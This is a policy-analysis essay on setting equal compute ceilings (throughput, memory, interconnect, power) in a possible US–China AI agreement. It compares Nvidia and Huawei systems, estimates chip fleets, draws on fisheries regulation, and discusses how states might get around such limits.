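For running models, the totals still impose a maximum, but a looser one. If a unit of work takes a balanced chip *p* hours of prefill and *d* hours of decode, a million balanced chips complete 1,000,000/(*p* + *d*) units an hour. The totals prevent any fleet from completing more than 1,000,000/max(*p*, *d*). The greatest possible gain from mixing is therefore

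$$\frac{p+d}{\max(p,\ d)} \le 2.$$

Specialising its chips could at most double a country's output. That is a far tighter limit than a cap on total throughput alone, which would let a fleet of H20s have eight times the memory bandwidth of the H100s it replaced. But doubling the number of AI agents a country can run would still matter if its rival couldn't do the same, and the two countries' official totals would still look equal.

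The argument also depends on the totals covering what matters. According to the OSD Historical Office, James Schlesinger, the American defence secretary during much of SALT II, complained that equal numbers of missiles and bombers meant little while Soviet missiles had much more throw-weight. A launcher total that let each side choose its own mix also let it choose bigger missiles.

SRAM chips create a similar problem. The American definition of memory bandwidth covers only DRAM, so a country could add racks of Groq's SRAM chips, and the decode speed they provide, without using any of its bandwidth allowance. Counting SRAM bandwidth in full would make the chips practically impossible to buy, because each rack would use as much of the allowance as about 11,500 H100s. A country limited to the bandwidth of a million H100s would reach its limit with 87 racks, which together could hold only about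 11 TB of model weights.

### Four rules for mixing

Negotiators could leave the mix entirely open or restrict it in one of three ways.

| Rule | Acceptance | Substitution | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full freedom under totals | Easiest for countries with different fleets | Up to twofold when running models, if the totals cover the right properties | Number of chips of each type, times agreed specifications |
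| Freedom within sublimits | Harder, because a sublimit may fall mainly on one side | Less, depending on the sublimit | Also requires a definition of each restricted category |
| Capped transfers | Requires an agreed starting allowance for each category | Small shifts between neighbouring types | Also requires a record of transfers |
| Agreed exchange rates | Requires a judgement about the relative value of chips | As much as the rates allow | Simple once the rates exist, but each new chip needs one |

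Letting each side mix its chips freely requires the fewest political decisions. If the limits cover total throughput, memory bandwidth and power, an inspector checks whether each total is still below its ceiling, and doesn't need to know whether a new chip replaced an old one or what job it does. The 1969 worry about illegal additions remains, because an inspector still has to confirm that retired chips are gone, but their type no longer matters.

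Sublimits can reduce the gain from specialisation without removing it. Suppose the agreement in the example allowed only 300,000 memory-heavy chips. A country that could buy only the two specialised types would complete 545,000 units of work an hour instead of 800,000. If it could also buy balanced chips, it could complete about 688,000. Designers would also have a reason to make chips that fell just outside the definition of "memory-heavy".

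A one-way rule, like the one that let missiles be moved from land to sea, is a special kind of sublimit. An agreement might let owners replace chips suited to training with ones suited only to decode, but not the reverse. This makes sense if the two governments fear large training runs more than large numbers of agents, but it would not suit a government that fears both.

Capped transfers suit chips less well than ships. The London treaty could measure both destroyers and light cruisers in tons, but chips have no such common unit. Suppose an agreement allotted each side the best mix above and let it increase either category by 10%, reducing the other by the same number of chips. Replacing 40,000 memory-heavy chips with throughput-heavy ones would add 70,000 units of throughput and put the fleet slightly over its total throughput limit. The country would therefore have to obey the limits on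 totals as well as the transfer limit, which would then seem to add little except reassurance for a side that fears a sudden change in the other's fleet.

Exchange rates are the hardest to justify, because each measure gives a different rate. In the example, one throughput-heavy chip is worth eight memory-heavy ones by throughput, 1.25 by power and a third of one by memory bandwidth. Real chips differ even more. By Ali and colleagues' figures, one Cerebras WSE-3, a wafer-sized processor, equals about 126 H100s by advertised throughput, 6,300 by memory bandwidth, roughly 35 by power and half of one by memory capacity. Negotiators would have to settle any single rate politically, as they apparently did for cruisers in 1930.

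The best general rule is therefore to let each side mix its chips freely under well-chosen totals, with a separate category for SRAM chips. Their bandwidth isn't fairly comparable with that of ordinary memory, so negotiators could leave it out of the bandwidth total and put a sublimit on the chips themselves, perhaps by power. The two sides would have to agree on that sublimit directly, but only for this one class of chip. They could also borrow the London treaty's reporting rule, which required each navy to declare a ship's class and main specifications within a month of starting it and again within a month of completing it. A similar declaration for each large chip installation would show a shift towards training or decode while the other side still had time to respond.

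## How would the same ceilings fall on American and Chinese fleets?

The freedom to mix chips helps a country less if it can't buy the ones it wants. American export rules keep Nvidia's best chips off the legal market in China, and Chinese chips need more memory and electricity for the same throughput. If negotiators set equal ceilings in the proportions of a leading Nvidia system, a Chinese fleet built from the nearest Huawei equivalent would reach its power ceiling at about 43% of the permitted throughput.

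### Two fleets of very different size

No public source has a firm count of China's AI chips. The most detailed estimate, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| How Chinese companies got the chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | H20, H800, A100 |
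| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | H100, H200, B200 |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Recent Nvidia chips, mostly in South-East Asia |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

A companion estimate from ChinaTalk, based on the work that Chinese models do rather than on chip shipments, reached the same total. The writers didn't compare results until both had finished, but the ranges are so wide that the match could be luck.

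Foreign chips supply about two-thirds of the total, and the Chinese chips also rely partly on foreign manufacturers. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reported that TSMC in Taiwan had made the processors in most Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, and that Samsung had supplied much of the memory.

Smuggled chips are the hardest part of the stock inside China to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is higher than ChinaTalk's median, but both sources imply that China had a little under two million H100-equivalents within its borders.

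Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) gives a more recent, official figure of 2,592 EFLOPS of AI computing in China at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. Xinhua doesn't give the number format, so the total could be equivalent to 2.6 million H100s if measured at 16 bits, or 1.3 million at 8 bits.

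The American fleet is several times larger than the Chinese one. Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, about 14 million H100-equivalents out of roughly 20 million. Google had about 5 million, mostly in its own TPU chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled or rented chips.

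*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1 for late 2026. The writer Dan Wang puts it at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The Chinese academician Wu Hequan gave a far smaller gap, with 46% of global computing capacity for the United States and 21% for China, as reported in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026). His count appears to cover all kinds of computing, so it is a poor guide to the gap in AI chips.

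These numbers go out of date quickly. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) calculates that Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is about 70% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the AI computing capacity China owns or rents.

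Chinese buyers are also shifting from Nvidia chips to Huawei's. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), citing the research firm IDC, reports that about 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplied 678,000 of them, down 44% from a year earlier, and Huawei supplied 572,000, up 86%.

### Scarce memory and plentiful electricity

Chinese companies have more trouble getting high-bandwidth memory than making processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei sells chips with memory it brands as its own, but hasn't said who makes that memory.

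By Patel and colleagues' count, Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted sales of it. That was enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, which together have the throughput of about 1.3 million H100s. The shortage has since become so severe that Huawei has told some clients to find their own memory (Stan, 2026, *HBM smuggling*).

The Chinese memory maker CXMT planned to start producing HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, by the end of 2026. Only 20–30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at the Korean leader SK Hynix, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). At those rates, CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones.

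Electricity is much less of a problem for China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, estimate that China has over 24 GW of data centres of all kinds and that the United States will have 56 GW by the end of 2026. They warn that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. But even if all the AI chips in China were as power-hungry as Huawei's CloudMatrix system, they would draw only about 3.3 GW. Chinese builders also routinely finish a 100 MW site in under a year.

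American companies face shortages too. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing this year.

### CloudMatrix 384 against GB200 NVL72

Whole systems are a better basis for comparison than chips because their power use includes switches and cooling as well as processors. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. Each Ascend has less than a third of a Blackwell's throughput, so Huawei uses more than five times as many chips.

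These figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The link speeds are for one direction.

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | CloudMatrix relative to NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput, 16 bits, dense | 180 PFLOPS | 300 PFLOPS | 1.7× |
| Memory capacity | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 3.6× |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 2.1× |
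| Links within the system | 64.8 TB/s | 134.4 TB/s | 2.1× |
| Links to other systems | 3.6 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 5.3× |
| Power, everything included | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9× |

One PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second. Huawei's system has higher throughput than Nvidia's, but it exceeds Nvidia's by an even larger factor in every other row.

### Equal ceilings in Nvidia's proportions

Suppose an agreement allows each side the total throughput, memory, interconnect and power of 1,000 NVL72 racks. A Chinese fleet would need 600 CloudMatrix systems to reach the throughput ceiling. Dividing those systems' total memory, interconnect or power by its ceiling shows how many times over the limit they would be. The inverse of that ratio is the share of the permitted throughput that China could reach before hitting that ceiling.

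| | Ceiling | Needed by 600 CloudMatrix systems | Need ÷ ceiling | Share of permitted throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 145 MW | 335 MW | 2.31 | 43% |
| Memory capacity | 13,800 TB | 29,520 TB | 2.14 | 47% |
| Memory bandwidth | 576,000 TB/s | 737,400 TB/s | 1.28 | 78% |
| Links within systems | 64,800 TB/s | 80,640 TB/s | 1.24 | 80% |
| Throughput | 180,000 PFLOPS | 180,000 PFLOPS | 1.00 | 100% |

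In general, if *L* is the ceiling on a dimension and *N* is what a fleet needs of it to reach the throughput ceiling, then

$$\text{share of permitted throughput} = \min_i \frac{L_i}{N_i},$$

where *i* runs over all the ceilings, including the one on throughput.

Power is the binding limit. China could run 259 CloudMatrix systems, with the throughput of about 78,500 H100s. The United States could run all 1,000 of its racks, with the throughput of about 182,000. China would therefore have 43% of the American throughput. That share is the ratio of the two systems' energy efficiency, so making the ceilings ten times larger would not change it. Patel and colleagues write in their text that Huawei's system uses 4.1 times the power of Nvidia's, rather than the 3.9 times in the table, which would lower the share to 41%.

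The gap is smaller for some kinds of work. China's 259 systems would have 92% of the permitted memory capacity and 55% of the permitted memory bandwidth, so they would do a little more than half as much decoding as the American fleet. But all these shares assume that the chips reach their advertised speeds, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips and software do.

A national ceiling on links between systems would be even harsher on China, which would reach it with only 31% of the throughput that America could have under the same ceiling. Chips on both sides have a 50 GB/s network connection, and China needs 3.2 times as many chips for the same throughput. A Chinese company could comply by fitting slower network cards, though this would hamper training somewhat. It has no similarly easy way to reduce its power needs.

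A per-chip limit on interconnect would reverse the burden. An Nvidia chip can send 900 GB/s to other chips in its system, while a Huawei chip can send 350 GB/s. A ceiling between those figures would force Nvidia to slow its links but would not affect Huawei's CloudMatrix.

### Equal ceilings in Huawei's proportions

If negotiators kept the power ceiling at 145 MW but set the other ceilings to match 259 CloudMatrix systems, the throughput ceiling would fall to 77,700 PFLOPS. China could still run all 259 systems. The United States would reach the throughput ceiling with about 432 racks, which use 43% of the permitted power, and would have to give up the other 568.

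They could instead leave the throughput ceiling at 180,000 PFLOPS and raise the others to what 600 CloudMatrix systems need. China's throughput would then rise 2.3-fold, while the American fleet could keep its 1,000 racks. Either option would equalize the two sides' throughput, by lowering the American total or raising the Chinese one.

With ceilings in Huawei's proportions, a fleet of NVL72s always reaches the throughput ceiling first, because CloudMatrix needs more of everything else per operation. These proportions are therefore not unfair to the United States in the way that Nvidia's are to China, but they leave the other ceilings too loose for American fleets. At 180,000 PFLOPS, American companies would have 190 MW of unused power and 28% more memory bandwidth than their racks need. They could use this slack by replacing some racks with memory-heavy chips, which is the substitution that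 the extra ceilings were meant to prevent.

### Rubin against the Ascend 950DT

The difference in proportions has grown since those systems appeared. Nvidia now has Rubin, and Huawei has the Ascend 950DT, its version of the Ascend 950 for decode and training. The last column below shows where a fleet of 950DTs would stop under ceilings set in Rubin's proportions.

| | Rubin | Ascend 950DT, as announced | Share of permitted throughput |
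|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput, 8 bits, dense | 17.5 PFLOPS | 1 PFLOPS | 100% |
| Memory capacity | 288 GB | 144 GB | 11% |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 27% |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 3 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 9% |

A national total for interconnect means little, so memory capacity is the limit that matters most. Ceilings equal to a million Rubins would allow China two million 950DTs, which would provide 11% of the permitted throughput. Power would bind before memory capacity only if a 950DT drew more than 1.15 kW, half of Rubin's rating. If it drew 1 kW, an agreement that capped only throughput, memory bandwidth and power would allow China slightly more throughput, 13% of the ceiling, and power would again be the binding limit.

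The shares depend heavily on the number format. Rubin is unusually fast at 8 bits. At 16 bits, all three would roughly double if the Ascend runs at half its 8-bit speed, which is typical. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and expected the gap to reach seventeenfold by 2027. By TPP, Rubin is already 17.5 times as powerful as the 950DT.

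### Shadow prices

Economists call the value of one more unit of a limited resource its shadow price. The shadow price is zero for any limit a country has not reached, because raising that limit doesn't let the country do anything new.

With the ceilings in Nvidia's proportions and value measured in throughput, China has reached only its power ceiling. Each extra megawatt would let it add about 540 H100-equivalents, until it reached the memory ceiling after about 12 MW. Beyond that, more power would add no throughput without more memory.

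The United States has reached every ceiling. An extra megawatt alone would add no computing capacity, because the country could not install more racks without exceeding the limits on throughput and memory. Losing a megawatt would remove about 1,250 H100-equivalents, more than twice what China would gain from receiving it. If the ceilings followed Huawei's proportions, the United States would leave more than half of its power allowance unused and could give up a megawatt without losing any capacity. This difference makes a bargain possible, because each side can concede what it values least.

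Shadow prices also depend on what a country can get without an agreement. Suppose each side's ceilings allowed 10 million H100-equivalents in NVL72 proportions, with 8 GW of power. The United States already has more than that and would have to remove chips immediately. China would reach the power ceiling only at about 4.3 million H100-equivalents, so for now a higher ceiling would have no value to it. Memory supply and export controls would limit China more than the agreement would.

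Market prices give a rough idea of how tight those existing restraints are. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports sellers asking up to $3.4 million for a server, five to six times the American price. Part of the markup pays smugglers for their risk, so it overstates how much more the computing is worth in China, but buyers wouldn't pay it if they had cheaper alternatives.

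Huawei's prices suggest that memory in particular is a constraint. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for an Ascend 950DT card, 20–50% more than two months earlier. The rising cost of high-bandwidth memory caused the increase. A Chinese negotiator might therefore accept a tight ceiling on memory capacity today for little in return, and regret it once CXMT's production improved.

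### If Chinese memory or efficiency improves

A larger supply of the same memory would let Huawei build more CloudMatrix systems, but it would not change the 43%. CXMT could get almost three times as many working chips from the same production if it raised its yield from 25% to 70%. China would then reach the same power ceiling sooner.

Changes to the system itself have less obvious effects. The table shows where each ceiling in NVL72 proportions would stop a modified CloudMatrix fleet.

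| Change to CloudMatrix | Power | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Links within systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 47% | 78% | 80% | 43% |
| 50% more memory capacity | 43% | 31% | 78% | 80% | 31% |
| 25% less power | 58% | 47% | 78% | 80% | 47% |
| 50% less power | 86% | 47% | 78% | 80% | 47% |
| 50% less power and half the memory stacks | 86% | 93% | No limit | 80% | 80% |

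If Huawei's memory supply improved and it put 50% more memory on each chip, its permitted throughput would fall by more than a quarter. That would be an odd result for an agreement, though the extra memory might be worth the lost throughput for serving long conversations.

Better energy efficiency alone helps little. After a 7.5% cut in power, memory capacity becomes the binding limit, and further cuts add nothing. Huawei would have to remove memory as well to benefit from further cuts. It could do that fairly easily, since it chose to install so much, but large improvements in efficiency require better manufacturing processes, which export controls restrict.

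The American proportions will also change. If Nvidia's next chips do more arithmetic per watt, ceilings based on them will be tighter for China even if Huawei keeps improving at the same rate.

### What each government would object to

China's strongest objection would be that the United States helped create the handicap. Huawei makes inefficient chips partly because American controls keep it from using the best manufacturing. China also has about 1.5 million H20s, by ChinaTalk's figures, because Nvidia designed that chip to fit American rules. If the ceilings were set in the proportions of an NVL72, a fleet of H20s would reach the bandwidth ceiling at 12% of the permitted throughput.

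If export controls continued, the United States could also more than double or halve China's permitted computing by changing its licence policy, without amending the treaty. Under the 145 MW ceiling, China could have 78,500 H100-equivalents if it had to use CloudMatrix and 182,000 if it could buy NVL72s. China would probably ask for relief from the controls before accepting such a ceiling.

That request might find some support in Washington. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* considers two directions for American policy, a transactional deal with China or strict enforcement of the controls, and expects something in between. But Chinese leaders may also want to keep protecting domestic chipmakers from Nvidia. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, treats tighter American controls as a spur to self-sufficiency. CXMT's third-quarter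 revenue was about seven times that of a year earlier.

American officials would worry about electricity if the agreement relaxed the power limit. IFP describes access to advanced chips as America's main advantage and notes that China has several times America's generating capacity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) reports that China's electricity boom could help it narrow the gap in AI. According to Patel and colleagues, China took about ten years to add as much capacity as the American grid has in total.

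A throughput ceiling would still restrain a country with unlimited power, because electricity performs no calculations without chips. The danger is that if the agreement collapsed, spare power and empty buildings would let China install new chips quickly, much as spare throw-weight would have let Soviet missiles carry more warheads. But China will have most of that power whether or not an agreement counts it, because data centres use only a small part of what its grid supplies.

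Americans who favour slowing AI could also object to equal totals. Parrack argues that the United States can limit spending on frontier research and still do more research or run more AI workers than China because its fleet is larger. Equal ceilings would remove the advantage this argument depends on. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) insists on reciprocal restraint from China, but China, with a seventh or a ninth of the computing power, may not see identical limits on research as reciprocal.

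### Unequal ceilings and other remedies

Negotiators could give each side the same throughput limit and let the other limits differ. In the example with 1,000 NVL72 racks, China would be allowed 335 MW of power and 29,520 TB of memory, while the United States would be allowed 145 MW and 13,800 TB. Both could then reach 180,000 PFLOPS.

The extra allowances would become more valuable if China got better chips. At NVL72's efficiency, 335 MW could support about 416,000 PFLOPS. The throughput ceiling would keep China from reaching that level while the agreement lasted, but China could use its extra memory bandwidth to do up to 28% more decode than the United States. The higher ceilings could therefore shrink on fixed dates, as the limits in START I did. Tying them to the efficiency of the chips China installs would be more precise, but would reward China for keeping inefficient chips.

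An alternative is to cap each side at its present total in every dimension, so that neither would have to adopt the other's proportions. China could keep its memory-heavy fleet and later use the large bandwidth allowance from its H20s for better chips.

Such a freeze would preserve an American lead of seven to nine times, and it is hard to imagine China accepting that. The two countries would also have to agree on a starting count. ChinaTalk's estimate for China ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, so China's allowance could vary by a factor of 2.7. To get credit for smuggled chips, China would have to declare them and the United States would have to agree to count them. Even the date would be contentious, because a fleet growing 146% a year grows 57% in six months.

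A simpler option is to leave out the dimension that divides the sides most. Here that is power, but leaving out power alone would raise China's share of the permitted throughput only from 43% to 47%, because memory capacity would become the binding limit. If the agreement left out both power and memory capacity, memory bandwidth would bind at 78%. If it left out bandwidth too, links within systems would bind at 80%.

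Equal ceilings on throughput and memory bandwidth would therefore have been a reasonable compromise for the 2025 systems, because they would have blocked large fleets of H20s without penalising CloudMatrix too heavily. SRAM chips would still need their own sublimit.

For the current chips, even that compromise is doubtful. If the ceilings on memory bandwidth and throughput were set in the same ratio as Rubin's, a fleet of 950DTs would reach the bandwidth ceiling at only 27% of the permitted throughput, measured at 8-bit speed. Raising the bandwidth ceiling enough for China to use its full throughput would allow an American fleet 3.6 times the memory bandwidth of Rubins with the same total throughput. The more the two countries' chips differ, the harder it is to set common ceilings that are fair to China and still prevent substitution by the United States.

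The United States could reduce the problem by selling China efficient chips up to the agreed ceilings. A Chinese fleet of NVL72s would reach every limit at the same point as an American one, so China would have less reason to demand extra power. The sales would also make China less dependent on Huawei's supply of memory. But China would keep the chips if the agreement failed, so American officials would have to trust the agreement more than they have trusted any chip arrangement so far.

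## What could still escape a list of ceilings?

A country that has reached its ceilings on throughput, memory, interconnect and power can still look for something the list leaves out, such as memory built into the processor or a training method that needs fewer operations. Fisheries regulators have faced this problem for more than fifty years, and economists have measured its cost.

### Tonnage and gear in British Columbia

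Canada began to limit the number of salmon boats in British Columbia in 1969, when it issued about 5,800 licences. Owners responded by fishing harder with each boat, so in 1971 the government also limited each boat's tonnage. Dupont (1989), in *Rent Dissipation in Restricted Access Fisheries*, describes how owners kept finding ways around new rules for the rest of the decade.

*Input Controls in a Fishery* (Dupont, 1990) examines what boat owners used in place of tonnage. It uses survey data for 245 boats from the 1982 season to estimate how much the use of labour, fuel and gear changes when a boat's tonnage rises by 1%. A negative figure means that owners substitute that input for tonnage.

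| Change in use, % | Seine boats | Gillnet-troll boats |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | −0.01 | +0.45 |
| Fuel | +0.34 | +0.57 |
| Gear | −0.43 | +1.61 |

Seine boats, which use large nets and crews of four to seven, made up for each 1% of lost tonnage with about 0.43% more gear. The smaller gillnet-troll boats used less of every other input when they had less tonnage. The gear estimates are imprecise, but troll boats behaved like seine boats, and gillnet boats behaved like gillnet-troll boats. The ceiling on tonnage therefore worked for gillnet and gillnet-troll boats, but seine and troll boats, which landed 62% of the catch, partly got around it.

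The earlier paper estimated the cost in rent, which is the revenue left after paying for every input, including what the owner's capital could have earned elsewhere. The 245 boats earned C$1.06 million in rent and could have earned C$4.41 million with the most profitable tonnage. For the whole fleet of 4,528 boats, Dupont estimated the effect of three successive reforms:

| | Rent, C$ million | Gain, C$ million |
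|---|---|---|
| Actual 1982 fleet | −39 | |
| Surplus boats removed | 14 | 53 |
| Owners also free to choose tonnage | 35 | 21 |
| Seine boats take the entire catch | 69 | 34 |

Substitution caused the smallest of the three losses. Dupont concluded that regulators had put too much effort into preventing it and too little into removing surplus boats and inefficient types.

Even the C$21 million may overstate the damage. The average seine boat was 23.9 tons, slightly above its most profitable size of 21.5 tons, and a ceiling can't explain why a boat is too big. Yet seine boats accounted for more than 60% of the gain in the sample. The differences between actual and most profitable tonnage were also not statistically significant.

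Other fisheries show the same behaviour. Boyce (2004) refers to considerable evidence that restricting one input leads owners to use more of others. In *Restricted capacity and rent dissipation in a regulated open access fishery*, Deacon, Finnoff and Tschirhart (2011) used data from the Alaskan pollock fishery to simulate a limit on capital. The boats' rents depended on how easily other inputs could replace the limited one, known as the elasticity of substitution. This elasticity also determines how much a country could gain from extra memory bandwidth under a throughput ceiling.

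### Length, horsepower and the fish hold

Off the north-eastern United States, regulators limited several properties of a boat together, as a joint cap on chips would. By 2014, an owner with a permit in a restricted fishery could replace a boat, but could increase its size and horsepower only once. The new or upgraded boat could exceed the original's length, gross tonnage and net tonnage by at most 10%, and its horsepower by at most 20%. (Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume, and net tonnage the part available for cargo.)

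The *Omnibus Amendment to Simplify Vessel Baselines* (2015), from NOAA, which regulates American sea fisheries, removed the two tonnage limits and the one-upgrade rule. NOAA said tonnage was the most variable specification and did little to limit capacity compared with length and horsepower. Dropping it could save an owner the expense of a survey, which was up to $375. NOAA expected the changes to halve the roughly $26,000 a year that owners spent on applications to replace boats.

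NOAA could loosen the list because it also had other controls. It noted that quotas, trip limits and limits on days at sea would still restrain boats if they did start catching more.

Nine years later, regulators added a different measure of volume. They announced in the Federal Register (2024) that boats with restricted permits for *Illex* squid may have their fish holds enlarged by at most 10%. Squid boats bring back large volumes, and an owner could greatly increase a boat's capacity by modifying the hold without changing the boat's length or engine. Many mackerel boats had been under a similar limit since 2011. One company that supported the rule warned that boats without a hold limit could enter the squid fishery and expand it.

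Opponents called the new limit redundant and said it would make suitable replacement boats harder to find. A commenter from one fishing company expected it to pay more than $30,000 to have its boats measured. The limit also came at an odd time, since the fleet had caught only 14–15% of its quota in 2022 and 2023, down from 98–113% in 2019–2021. Regulators agreed that suitable replacement boats would be harder to find, but went ahead because the number of active boats had risen the last time squid were plentiful.

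They had removed a limit that contributed little beyond the others and added one where owners could easily get around the existing rules. Negotiators could choose ceilings for chips in the same way. Dupont suggested measuring how easily owners can substitute one input for another before writing the rules, then limiting the inputs that are hardest to replace.

### Memory on the processor

A ceiling on DRAM bandwidth does not count SRAM, so designers could add more SRAM without reaching the ceiling. The specifications below come from Ali and colleagues, and the last column gives the number of chips needed to hold a 70 GB model, such as Llama 3 70B at 8 bits.

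| Chip | SRAM | SRAM bandwidth | Chips for 70 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, first generation | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | 305 |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 140 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 2 |
| Cerebras WSE-3T | 44 GB | 43,200 TB/s | 2 |

A single H100 can hold the same model, but it reads its memory at only 3.35 TB/s. The wafer-sized WSE-3 covers 46,225 mm², about 54 times the largest die that standard lithography can print, and its cabinet draws 23–25 kW. The WSE-3T, announced in August 2026, uses the same silicon, but Cerebras doubled the bandwidth by improving power delivery and cooling. A country could therefore gain a great deal of uncounted bandwidth without a new chip design.

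Long conversations worsen the capacity shortage. At 8-bit precision, the key-value cache for 128,000 tokens takes about 20 GB, which would fill the memory of about 40 more Groq 3 chips.

Users also gain much less speed than the bandwidth figures in the table suggest. The 305 first-generation Groq chips have about 7,000 times the bandwidth of an H100, but an independent test measured 284 tokens a second for one user of Llama 3 70B. Cerebras reports 2,100 for a similar model on the WSE-3. Services that run such models on GPUs deliver about 30 to 200, partly because their operators choose large batches over speed. The wafers are therefore roughly 10 to 70 times as fast for one user, which is still a large advantage for an agent that must work through thousands of steps in order.

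The throughput ceiling would limit how far a country could use this route. A first-generation Groq chip has 0.19 times the 16-bit throughput of an H100, so a country allowed a million H100-equivalents could own about 5.3 million Groq chips. Together they could hold about 17,000 copies of the 70 GB model, whereas a million H100s could hold a million copies.

A power ceiling, however, would encourage designers to use SRAM, which the bandwidth limit does not cover. Patel and Singh estimate that fetching data from off-chip memory takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as fetching it from SRAM, so the tighter the power limit, the more a designer gains by using SRAM.

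Processing-in-memory could also get around a bandwidth ceiling, because it puts arithmetic units in or beside the memory chips, so some data never has to travel to the main processor. A rule that counts traffic between processor and DRAM could miss work done inside the DRAM. Patel and Singh consider processing-in-memory the most promising near-term answer to slow memory. Negotiators could write sublimits for it and for SRAM, but only because both designs already exist.

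### Smaller models and slower links

Software can raise a ceiling without new hardware. Storing Llama 3 70B at 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 shrinks it from 140 GB to 35 GB. This raises the most a single user of one Rubin could get from about 137 tokens a second to about 549. According to Patel and Singh, one method compresses models to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy, and takes a few GPU-hours for a model with 175 billion parameters.

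Reducing a model from 16 bits per weight to 4 gives a fourfold gain in effective memory capacity and bandwidth, with almost no drawback. But the gain is mostly one-time, since a 4-bit model has few bits left to remove. Operators already use the technique widely, so negotiators could allow for it when they set the ceilings.

Limits on links between sites have a more serious weakness. Groups of chips can each train their own copy of the model for many steps and then combine the changes, instead of exchanging gradients at every step. If they combine changes every *H* steps, they send about 1/*H* as much data.

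In the earlier example, ten groups of 16 H100s train one model while staying at the 25 Gbit/s limit in the If Anyone Builds It draft. Each step takes about 1.8 minutes of calculation, and each exchange takes 13.4 minutes.

| Exchange of updates | Share of full speed |
|---|---|
| Every step | 12% |
| Every 100 steps | 93% |
| Every 500 steps | 98.5% |

The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from each token. The known losses are modest. In 2023, Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method matched the quality of ordinary training across eight groups with 500 times less communication, though only on models of up to 400 million parameters. In the company's 2025 experiments on models with billions of parameters, the loss in quality grew with the number of groups but shrank as models got larger. Those models were still far smaller than frontier ones.

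Scher and Thiergart expect that a state breaking a ban on large training runs would hide the work by spreading it over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. They therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. Spreading the work makes cluster limits much easier to evade, but a limit on total national throughput would still constrain the project because it covers every chip, wherever it is.

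In *Part III*, the last of three reports on building compliance checks into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that anyone could ever train a leading model by spreading the work across large numbers of home computers.

### Fewer operations for the same result

Better algorithms weaken every ceiling that limits training. If a developer finds a training method that needs a third as many operations, each chip does the work of three while the official totals stay the same.

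Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in under ten months. The cluster limit in the earlier example of a layered agreement, 10,000 H100-equivalents, would therefore have slowed the training of these models but not prevented it.

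A fixed ceiling also allows more capable AI as algorithms improve. Suppose new algorithms cut the operations needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. After three years, a million H100-equivalents could do what takes 27 million today. To keep capabilities from rising, the agreement would have to lower a ceiling of one million to about 37,000.

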